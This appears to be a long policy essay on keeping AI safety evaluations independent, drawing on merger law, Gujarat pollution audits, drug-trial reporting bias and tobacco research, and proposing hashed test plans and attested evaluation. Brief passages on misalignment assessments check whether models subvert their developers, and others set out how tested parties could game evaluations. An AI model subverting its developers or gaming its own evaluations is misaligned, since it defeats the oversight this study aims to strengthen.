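Regulators applying merger law examine who controls a company's commercial policy. That overlaps only partly with who controls its safety decisions, though some decisions, such as delaying a model, are both commercial and safety decisions.

A finding of no material influence therefore does not show that safety decisions are free of pressure. A supplier needs a strong hold over a developer to influence its strategy, but a remark from an account manager that the timing is awkward may be enough to get one paragraph in a test report softened. The tester may also soften the paragraph before anyone makes the remark, and then no document would record the pressure. The CMA's search of Google's and Anthropic's documents was a good way to look for commercial direction, but it could easily have missed this kind of self-censorship.

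A finding of influence also does not show that the supplier interfered with safety. The unredacted examples in the Microsoft decision concern funding, computing and business deals. OpenAI told the CMA that it alone decided how to divide its resources between research, safety work and products, and the CMA neither confirmed nor disputed the part about safety in its published decision. Microsoft might use its influence to make OpenAI more careful, because a dangerous ChatGPT would embarrass Microsoft too. Microsoft's unreviewed test of GPT-4 in India is a reason not to count on this, though Microsoft ran that test through its own product and did not need to pressure OpenAI.

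The auditors' standard of independence in appearance has a lower threshold for concern than merger law. Under that standard, the CMA's finding of "a high degree of material influence" would cast doubt on any test OpenAI ran on a Microsoft model. Even Google's relationship with Anthropic would need safeguards, although it passed the CMA's test.

### A supplier with 90 days' notice

Suppose Birch gets 40 percent of its computing from Alder, and Alder can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Birch has tested Alder's new model and is about to publish a harsh report. If Alder gave notice, Birch would need 270 days to replace the lost capacity and would have to do without it for the last 180.

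The damage depends on the share Birch cannot replace and the length of the gap:

computing lost = share not replaced × (replacement time − notice period)

For Birch, that is 0.40 × (270 − 90) = 72, so it would lose as much computing as the whole company uses in 72 days. The loss is zero if the notice period is as long as the replacement time.

Alternative supply reduces the first number in the formula. Birch could pay another cloud company to reserve capacity equal to 25 percent of its needs, available within the 90 days. This would cut the shortfall from 40 to 15 percent, and the loss would be 0.15 × 180 = 27 days. Longer notice reduces the second number. With 180 days' notice and no reserve, Birch would lose 0.40 × 90 = 36 days.

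A clause that forbids Alder to end the service because of a safety finding makes a cut-off less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would do. Suppose Birch's managers believe that a harsh report would raise the chance of a cut-off by 10 percentage points without the clause and by 4 points with it. The expected damage from publishing is the damage from a cut-off multiplied by that added chance.

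| Birch's contract | Loss if Alder ends the service | Expected loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | 72 days | 7.2 days |
| 90 days' notice, with the clause | 72 days | 2.9 days |
| 90 days' notice, with reserve capacity | 27 days | 2.7 days |
| 180 days' notice | 36 days | 3.6 days |
| 180 days' notice, with reserve capacity and the clause | 13.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 270 days' notice | None | None |

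The clause costs Birch less than reserve capacity but is less dependable, because reserve capacity helps whatever reason Alder gives for a cut-off. Alder could say that it needed the chips for its own models, which would often be true. Birch would then have to prove Alder's real motive, and a court might take two years to agree. A stronger clause would require Alder to prove that any cut-off in the year after a critical report was unrelated to the report, and to keep the service running until an arbitrator had decided.

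These averages understate the risk to a large training run. If Birch's next run needs 70 percent of its computing, the 60 percent it has left will not be enough, and the run may stop for the full 180 days. Reserve capacity might not help either. The FTC notes that software written for one kind of AI chip does not necessarily work on another, and that customers can use the chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' clouds. If Birch had built its training software around Alder's chips, it would need time to rewrite that software as well as to find new chips. Birch could shorten the delay by running some of its regular work on a second kind of chip before any dispute began.

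Notice periods also give no protection when a contract is about to expire. In the first example of Alder and Birch, Alder could have let the lease lapse without notice. Birch could have reduced the pressure this created by settling the renewal before the tests started, or by negotiating a right to extend the lease at a fixed price.

Birch's access to additional computing is harder to protect. If Birch needs 50 percent more next year, Alder can hurt it by declining to sell more, and suppliers seldom have to explain why they have no spare capacity. Birch could ask for guaranteed increases, but Alder would charge for holding chips that Birch might never use. The charge would be lower when chips are plentiful, because Birch could find another supplier and Alder would need its business. It would be higher when chips are scarce and Alder could quickly sell the capacity to someone else, which is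 also when Birch's testers have the most reason to avoid offending Alder.

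## Experiments and records from other industries

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether AI evaluators report more honestly when the company they are judging has no power over them. There are too few frontier developers, and they have tested one another too rarely, to make one possible. But economists have run such an experiment on factory auditors, and medicine and air pollution research have decades of records that outsiders can check. This evidence is stronger than the case histories from AI, but it comes from industries that differ from AI in important ways.

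### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The existing safeguards required auditors to hold a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

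Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The other half got four changes:

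- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect the checks. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the repeat measurements put 59 percent over it. The auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants just below the limit, where a reading takes no effort to invent and attracts little attention, but only 19 percent belonged there.

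Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within the limit, compared with about 5 percent under the new system. Some dishonesty remained under the new system, as auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit for particles.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants put less pollution into the water. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real. The share of plants within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties explain this pattern, because they gave the worst polluters the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit,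 but it threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

### Four changes at once

The trial shows that the four changes worked as a package, but not which of them were effective, because every plant in the new system got all four. Testing each change separately would have meant dividing the plants into several groups, each too small to produce a clear result.

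The researchers also expected the changes to depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Repeat measurements alone don't remove that incentive to be lenient. If auditors are assigned at random but the fee is too low, they don't have enough money to do the measurements. If the fee is raised but nobody checks the work, an auditor can easily skip the measurements and keep the money.

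In the trial, auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the first season, a year before the bonus for accuracy began, so the bonus was not essential. Their reported readings rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, which suggests that it also helped. This comparison is weaker because the bonus started for everyone in the new system at the same time, so another change that season might explain the rise.

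The trial also rules out the possibility that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. This is the most useful result for AI because few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models. It suggests developers could get more honest reports from the evaluators they already have by changing who selects, pays and checks them.

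### What two AI developers could copy

| Change in Gujarat | What it prevented | A version for AI developers | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Shopping for a lenient auditor | A neutral body decides who tests whom | Two companies leave nothing to randomise |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Rewarding a favourable report | A shared fund pays outside evaluators | The developer still controls access |
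| Repeat measurements | Inventing results without risk | Outsiders rerun a random share of the tests | They need the same model version and test materials |
| Bonus for accuracy | Profiting from careless work | Evaluators earn more when reruns agree with them | Many results depend on a grader's judgement |

The old system in Gujarat most resembles the market for third-party AI evaluators, whom developers choose and can decline to invite again. It is less like cross-testing, where a competitor pays its own testers, although repeated rounds of cross-testing also create an incentive for leniency.

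Random assignment is difficult because there are few frontier developers. If Alder and Birch are the only participants, they must test each other, and each can retaliate. With a third company, Cedar, Alder could test Birch, Birch could test Cedar and Cedar could test Alder, so no company would report on the one testing it. Cedar could still do Birch a favour by being harsh on Alder, but that requires a more complicated deal than two companies agreeing to be lenient with each other.

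The threat of a check is also weaker when there are few reports to check. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants three times each, so it could expect about nine checks a year if the colleges repeated a fifth of its visits. If Birch publishes two reports a year and an outsider repeats one in five, Birch can expect a check every two and a half years. It would be better for the outsider to rerun a random fifth of the tests in every report. If Birch falsified six of 60 test results, rerunning 12 tests would have about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of the six.

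In one respect, AI tests are easier to repeat than pollution measurements. A factory's emissions change from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let someone test it again a year later. The developer has to agree to this, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model without its permission, whereas they could take samples at a factory's outlet. The repeat test is also much less useful if a newer model has already replaced the old one.

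The largest difference is enforcement. Gujarat's regulator received the reports and could cut off a plant's electricity, and it had disconnected utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. No public body appears to routinely repeat AI developers' safety tests or to punish a company for a bad result. The trial is therefore good evidence that better arrangements would make AI reports more accurate, but weaker evidence that more accurate reports would make the models safer.

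### Drug trials and their sponsors

Rerunning tests exposes false results but does not reveal the tests a company chose not to publish. Medicine has much better evidence on this problem because researchers have compared thousands of drug studies by who paid for them.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined earlier comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, and found that studies sponsored by a product's manufacturer reported better results for it than other studies did. According to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. At that rate, if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

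The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers had examined this. Anthropic may have had the same problem in the joint tests of 2025, when it rated o4-mini more favourably in its opening summary than in the detailed section. Readers with little time are safer reading a sponsored study's results than its conclusion.

Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks of a trial's quality, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, did not explain the difference. A trial can pass all of these checks and still compare the sponsor's drug with too low a dose of a competing one. Similarly, an AI company can choose tests that suit its own model and then run every test correctly.

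The comparison is limited because sponsors were not randomly assigned to studies. Companies may pay for trials of drugs that are more likely to work, in which case part of the difference comes from the drugs rather than bias. The review also found no apparent difference in results on harms, which are closer to AI safety findings than results on whether a drug works. That is mildly reassuring, but a comparison with too little data can miss a real difference.

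Most sponsors in the review were studying their own products, whereas developers in a cross-test study a competitor's. Trials that compare two companies' drugs are closer to a cross-test. In 2006, the psychiatrist Stefan Heres and his colleagues examined such trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that about 90 percent of the industry-funded ones favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on who had paid. OpenAI and Anthropic did better in their 2025 tests, since neither ranked itself clearly above the other. But drug makers run these trials to sell drugs, and the 2025 tests had little direct effect on sales. Developers may behave more like drug makers if customers begin choosing models by their safety results.

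### The missing antidepressant trials

To sell a drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial results, including those it never publishes. In 2008, Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had worked at the FDA, and his colleagues used the agency's files to find out what had happened to 74 trials of 12 antidepressants.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
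|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Does not apply | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Medical journals made it look as if 94 percent of antidepressant trials had succeeded, but the FDA's files showed that only 51 percent had. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* (Ioannidis, 2008) cites this gap as a reason to doubt the many "positive" trials in the journals.

The bias also made the drugs look more effective than they were. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, which reused the data, reports that every drug's effect was 10 to 41 percent smaller in the FDA's files than in the journals. The drugs still worked better than a placebo on average, so the missing trials had exaggerated a real benefit, which is harder for readers to notice than a fraud about a useless drug.

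Of the 36 disappointing trials, 33 (92 percent) either went unpublished or were published as successes. The earlier calculation of a clean report's value assumed that developers might withhold half of such results, which is far less. Drug companies did this even though a regulator held the full results. AI developers do not have to file their safety tests with anyone in this way, so no outsider could repeat Turner's comparison for AI.

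### What registration changed

Medicine's main remedy was to make researchers register a trial before they know the result. Researchers state in the registry what they will measure, so others can tell when a trial's results go missing or its goal changes. Leading journals began to require registration in 2005, and a 2007 American law required companies to register many drug trials and post their results.

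The most striking evidence on registration comes from large trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reported in 2015 that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 had found a significant benefit in their main measure. Only 2 of the 25 published afterwards had, and researchers had registered all 25 in advance. Registration makes it harder for researchers to search through many measures and present the best one as the goal. It may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary heart treatment had also improved, leaving new treatments less room to show a benefit.

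Antidepressant research improved less. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that reporting bias was smaller for newer drugs than for older ones but had not gone away. Registration may have contributed to the improvement, along with legal pressure and public criticism of the companies. One weakness of registration is that somebody must compare the register with the publications and object to the differences.

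Alder and Birch could adopt registration without help from a regulator. They could use a third party as the referee that the 2025 exercise lacked. Before testing began, each could give the third party a dated list of its planned tests, and the third party could publish the list alongside the results.

A public register would cause problems that medicine does not have. If Alder could read Birch's planned tests in advance, it could train its model to pass them, so the list would have to stay sealed until the tests were over. Drug trials take years and cost enough to make each one noticeable, whereas an AI team may run hundreds of small automated tests in a week, change them as it learns and abandon most of them for good reasons. Registering every one would make the important tests hard to find and reveal too much about unreleased products. The companies could limit the register to tests they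 intend to use in a joint report or a release decision, but they would then have to stop testers from trying out a test privately and registering it only if they liked the result.

### Two jointly funded research bodies

The Health Effects Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research both spent industry money on questions whose answers could hurt their funders. Both had outside scientists and promised independence, but only the Health Effects Institute became widely trusted. That difference is relevant to any fund or standards body that AI developers finance together.

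| | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers | Tobacco companies |
| Who chose projects | A research committee | The scientific director, advised by outside scientists, for ordinary grants; company lawyers for "special projects" |
| Who reviewed results | A separate review committee | No comparable separate committee is known |
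| Who could stop publication | No sponsor, under the institute's policy | Scientists with ordinary grants could publish; the council had more say over research under contract |

The Health Effects Institute started in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. The EPA credits it with more than 280 research projects and more than 200 reports. One committee selects and oversees the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results, according to HEI Energy, an affiliate with the same structure. This separation reduces the self-review threat that auditors worry about, because the people who chose a study do not judge its quality.

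The two main sponsors also want different things. Vehicle makers benefit if a study finds that exhaust does little harm, while the EPA needs findings that will support its rules against legal challenges. Neither would keep funding the institute for long if it favoured the other.

Praise for the Health Effects Institute often comes from interested parties. The institute's own *Energy Research Program* (2025) describes its research as having played a "prominent and critical role" in American air standards. A better test came in the late 1990s, after two large studies linked fine particles in the air to early death. Industry groups wanted the raw data, but the scientists had promised their subjects confidentiality. The institute chose a separate team, which examined the data privately, reran the analysis and confirmed the main findings in 2000. The result was unwelcome to the vehicle makers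 that helped fund the institute.

Alder and Birch could use a similar arrangement for secret test results. For example, OpenAI claimed that its grader marked Claude too harshly on jailbreaks. An independent team could have examined all the answers under a confidentiality agreement, checked the claim, and published only its conclusion.

### The tobacco companies' council

American cigarette makers set up a research committee in 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, a critical history, the companies promised an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry", but the committee rarely supported research that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer.

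The advisory board had a real role in funding decisions. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, the council's former vice president testified that the board rated grant applications and that the scientific director used its advice to decide which to fund. McAllister testified for the tobacco companies, but his description is compatible with the case against them, because the companies could also bypass the board.

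Tobacco company lawyers ran the "special projects" in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). They bypassed the advisory board and gave grants to scores of scientists and research organisations whose work might help the industry in court. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a study of leaked and official documents, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects.

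The US government sued the companies in 1999, and Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against most of them in 2006. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016), she made over 4,000 findings of fact and found "overwhelming evidence" of an illegal racketeering enterprise. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she singled out the lawyers for their central role in the fraud. The council was also a defendant, but by the time of the ruling it had closed as part of a 1998 settlement with the states.

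The government had also alleged that the companies agreed to limit their own biological research so that none of them would produce evidence of harm. *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry* (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, 2005) sets out this claim and the companies' denials. Such an agreement would resemble the German carmakers' pact on exhaust cleaning, except that it would have restricted what the companies learned as well as what they sold. AI developers that pool their safety research should therefore keep their own testing programmes.

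The council shows that a formal structure is weak evidence of independence. Outsiders learned how the special projects worked mainly from leaks and lawsuits, after decades of public assurances. A joint AI fund would need rules that cover all the safety research its members pay for together, including work that their lawyers or public relations staff commission. It would also need an outside auditor who could trace the payments.

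### Which body an AI fund would resemble

A fund or standards body paid for only by AI developers would have sponsors who all benefit from reassuring findings, as the council did. Unlike the tobacco companies, several AI developers openly warn that their products could be dangerous, and their staff publish research on the dangers. Still, a critical report on one leading model could lead to regulation of all leading models. Adding a sponsor with different interests, such as a government agency or an insurer that has to pay for accidents, would make the body more like the Health Effects Institute.

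These are only two organisations, and they differed in much more than their rules. Tobacco companies were defending a product that killed many of its regular users, and honest research could not have rescued their position. Vehicle makers could fit cleaner engines and keep selling cars. The institute might have done well even with weaker rules, and the council's sponsors might have evaded stronger ones.

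The institute's methods would also be too slow for some AI questions. In 1986, six years after it opened, the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. Diesel exhaust was still worth studying when the results arrived, but an AI model tested on that schedule would be off the market years before its results were ready. Because a joint institute could not advise on next month's release, it could leave urgent tests to evaluators who already have access and study questions that outlast any one model, such as whether automatic graders favour models from their own company.

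## Methods an outsider can use to check independence

Journalists, investors and researchers outside an AI partnership can check independence by looking for evidence left by contracts, reports and public decisions. A regulator can do the same and also demand the documents. Outsiders cannot repeat an evaluator's tests on an unreleased model, whereas Gujarat's regulator could have engineers repeat an auditor's measurements at a factory.

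### Nine tests

| Kind of independence | Test | What would answer it | How a company could pass without being independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Has a safety board ever delayed a release? | Dated minutes, sworn testimony, a launch date that slipped | Count a delay that the engineers needed anyway |
| Decision | Who can end the contract, and for what reasons? | The termination clause and the renewal date | Sign a long contract but rely on the partner for extra chips |
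| Decision | Has one partner acted against the other's wishes? | A launch, pause or deal that the other opposed | Disagree over something cheap |
| Judgement | Did each partner publish something that hurt the other? | The reports, and the release dates of the models they criticise | Criticise a model that a better one has already replaced |
| Judgement | Who pays the testers, and who might hire them next? | Funding statements, shareholdings, rules on job offers | Pay no fee, but control the access that testers need |
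| Judgement | Can the testers choose what to examine? | The agreed scope, and a list of refused requests | Grant every request within a scope that leaves out the main risks |
| Publication | Could the company block or cut the report, and did it? | A statement on vetoes and redactions | Hold a veto over testers who write mildly to avoid it |
| Publication | Do the results match a plan fixed in advance? | A dated plan that nobody could change later | Try the tests privately before writing the plan |
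| Publication | Would readers learn that a partner had withdrawn? | A list of participants from the start | Withdraw before anyone publishes the list |

A test is more informative if companies that lack independence seldom pass it. Suppose a journalist thinks a partnership has a 50 percent chance of being independent. If 90 percent of independent partners and 60 percent of dependent ones publish criticism of each other, finding such criticism should raise the journalist's estimate only to 60 percent (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60)).

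Criticism of a flagship model just before its launch is rarer. Suppose 50 percent of independent partners publish it and only 5 percent of dependent ones do. An outsider who starts with a 50 percent chance that a partner is independent would raise it to 91 percent after finding such criticism. Finding none would lower it only to 34 percent, because half of the independent partners don't publish any either.

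### Launch dates, contracts and filings

Zico Kolter's testimony that OpenAI's safety committee twice asked for a delay is the best public evidence on whether boards affect launches. It would be stronger if it included the planned launch dates. If a developer announces a launch for May 10, its board gets a bad test result on May 3, and the launch moves to July, the order of events suggests that the board made a difference. Outsiders would not notice the delay if the developer had never announced a date.

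Investors may soon have better documents than journalists have had. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has filed a prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks and file the contracts on which its business substantially depends. It can black out some confidential terms, such as prices, if they are not material to investors. A reader can still look for the length of a computing contract, the grounds for ending it and any warning about dependence on one supplier, though the contract would not show informal pressure.

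A journalist without documents can ask each partner the same narrow question separately, such as whether either can withdraw the other's access without giving a reason. If the answers differ, at least one company has misunderstood or misdescribed the contract. If both refuse to answer, the journalist learns little, because the contract may forbid them to answer.

One event can also be evidence for one partner's independence and against the other's. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in 2025, it showed that it could act against OpenAI's wishes and that OpenAI's use of Claude depended on Anthropic's consent.

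### Money, jobs and friendships

METR's November review of AI research at Anthropic shows what testers can disclose about themselves. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR reported that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Its policy now requires a researcher in that position to withdraw from the work. METR also said that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time.

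Readers could not have learned of the job offer without the disclosure. An evaluator with no such disclosures may have no conflicts or may not report them, so a published policy on what staff must disclose is more useful than a lack of disclosures.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access and tokens (free use of their models).

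Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR said in May that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Mother Jones notes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board. Nothing suggests that this affected a finding, but an auditor would expect a safeguard, such as keeping her off assessments of OpenAI. An outsider could check for such a safeguard by comparing an assessment's author list with the evaluator's published rules.

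A business relationship is easier to spot. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would fund the work directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture does not meet.

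Outsiders can also look for signs of pressure by comparing the scope an evaluator requested with the scope it was given, if the evaluator publishes both. According to thezvi, METR had asked OpenAI to let it analyse internal incidents, and used the Hugging Face attack as its example. OpenAI instead agreed to a study of one training run. Readers could see the difference because METR's proposal was public.

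Rules about staff contacts also need checking. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Apollo could make that claim testable by publishing how many such people it asked to speak to and how many OpenAI refused.

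### Vetoes, redactions and silent exits

METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) opens with a statement that other evaluators could copy. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but that it had made no redactions and its feedback had led only to minor changes that left their conclusions the same. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

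The statement distinguishes the company's power to redact from its use of that power. Even an unused veto can affect a draft if the authors leave out what they expect the company to reject. A reader told only that Anthropic had made no redactions might wrongly assume that the authors had been free to publish anything.

METR was unusually open about its editorial choices in its spring report on four developers. It said it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, which is normal editing. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. These last two choices made cooperation easier but made the report less useful to anyone choosing between developers.

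METR offered the companies a "silent exit option", which suggests that a developer could have left the project without readers finding out. When companies can leave this way, the published reports may cover only those that were comfortable with their results. The simplest remedy is to name the participants before the work starts.

An outsider can sometimes test a company's claim that information must stay secret by checking what a competitor publishes. METR's November review concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the review. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI soon published richer data on how AI was affecting its own research and found only a small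 increase in its models' rate of progress. OpenAI's disclosure makes it reasonable to ask Anthropic which details were too sensitive to release, though it doesn't prove that the redactions were unnecessary, because the two companies may have different secrets.

### Fixing a test plan with a hash

Before they start, partners can also make their work easier to check. For example, they can commit to a test plan without revealing it, so that the tested company can't train its model to pass.

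The method uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the string to the file, or to find two files with the same string. If Birch is testing Alder's model, the steps are:

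1. Birch writes a plan that lists every test, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure.
2. Birch adds a long random number to the file.
3. Birch calculates the hash and publishes it, with the date, somewhere that neither company can alter.
4. Birch runs the tests.
5. Birch publishes its results with the original plan and the random number. Anyone can calculate the hash again and check that it matches.

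A sufficiently long random number prevents Alder from guessing the plan. Without it, if Alder knew the plan's format and that Birch chooses from 40 well-known tests, there would be only 2^40 possible selections to check, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try them all in about 18 minutes and find the one that matches.

With a single hash, Birch has to reveal the whole plan or none of it, which is awkward if some tests must stay secret. Birch can instead hash each test separately, with its own random number, and publish all the hashes. If it publishes 60 hashes and later reveals 57 tests, readers know that three are missing. They can then ask why, and a trusted third party can inspect those three privately.

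A matching hash proves that the plan existed by the published date and that nobody has changed it since, but not that Birch ran the tests properly or reported the scores correctly. The plan might also be too vague to constrain anyone, since a line such as "We will test for deception" would fit almost any result.

Birch could cheat by publishing the hashes of eight plans and later revealing only the one that gave a convenient result. A register that accepts only one plan per project, countersigned by both companies, would prevent this. It would be harder to stop Birch from running the tests before it writes the plan. If Birch reaches the model through Alder's API, Alder's usage records may show these early runs, but Alder has no reason to report them if they led Birch to drop a test that would have embarrassed Alder.

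The same method could expose mutual leniency. Before exchanging drafts, Alder and Birch could each publish a hash of their draft and give the draft to a referee. After the final reports were published, the referee could check that each draft matched its hash, compare it with the final report, and say whether either company had softened its findings. This would still miss any softening before the first draft.

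### Running a test in protected hardware

A hashed plan doesn't show which model was tested. Alder could give Birch access to a more cautious version than the one it sells, and Birch would have trouble noticing through an API. Substitutions do happen, though not necessarily to deceive. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models with answers from the models Meta had released. In 11 cases the answers differed by more than chance would explain. Their statistical method requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for Claude or ChatGPT.

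Attested evaluation deals with this problem by running the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. It works as follows:

1. Alder and Birch agree on a program that will run the test, and both calculate its hash.
2. The computer loads the program into the protected environment. The chip calculates the program's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer controls. The signed statement is called an attestation.
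3. Alder and Birch each check the signature and the hash. If both are correct, Alder sends its encrypted model and Birch sends its encrypted questions.
4. The program decrypts both, calculates their hashes, runs the test and deletes the model and the questions.
5. The program releases the score, together with the hashes of the model and the test, in a signed record that anyone can check.

Alder never sees the questions, and Birch never gets a copy of the model. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype called Attestable Audits and used it to run common benchmarks on Llama 3.1. The prototype shows that the idea works with an openly available model. A frontier model spread over many chips would be harder to protect, and a test in which a model uses tools over several hours is more complicated than a list of questions.

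The signed record proves that a specific program ran a specific test on a specific model and got that score. To show that customers use the same model, Alder would also have to run its public service in protected hardware and publish matching hashes. The score would not reflect the extra instructions and filters in Alder's products unless the test included them.

Attestation also doesn't stop a company from repeating a test until its model passes. A model that passes 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of passing at least once in ten runs (1 − 0.8^10). Birch could prevent this by keeping the key to its questions on its own server, releasing the key once for each planned run and publishing a record of every release. Combined with a hashed plan, the record would show readers how many runs there should be.

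The test also requires trust in the hardware. In October 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge attestations. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which Alder has if the test runs in its own data centre. Running the test in a third party's building would be safer. Nvidia, whose chips many developers use, also trains AI models, so a test of a competitor's model might depend on Nvidia's signature.

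Neither method shows whether a test was worth running, and even a perfectly attested score on an easy test would be misleading. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results meant much outside the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### Standards for outside assessment

Several groups have proposed standards for judging whether an assessment deserves trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Higher levels give more confidence in an audit's findings. They want auditors to examine a developer's internal uses of AI, information security and safety decisions as well as the products it sells. This would cover the kind of human mistake that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

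The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Level 1 (AAL-1) roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access. Level 4 would provide "treaty-grade" assurance, strong enough for countries that don't trust one another to rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally, so a company could meet the baseline even if its auditor accepted much of the evidence without verifying it.

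The levels grade how much an audit can establish, which depends only partly on the auditor's independence. A lenient auditor with excellent access could still write a weak report. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, also runs AVERI, the institute that promotes these audits. It has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described the donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may be true, but AVERI sets standards for auditors and should apply the same disclosure rules to its own donors.

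METR's October 2026 proposal on alignment assessments is more specific about access. It describes a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. Outside experimenters would ideally have access to training code and the company's simulation tools, Mother Jones reported. They could then design their own experiments instead of checking the company's. They would still have to trust that the company's records were complete, unless they could compare those records with another source. METR does this kind of work, so it would benefit if developers adopted its proposal.

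Apollo Research's evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. At OpenAI, they will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. A fixed claim makes it harder for an evaluator to switch to an easier question. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on real decisions.

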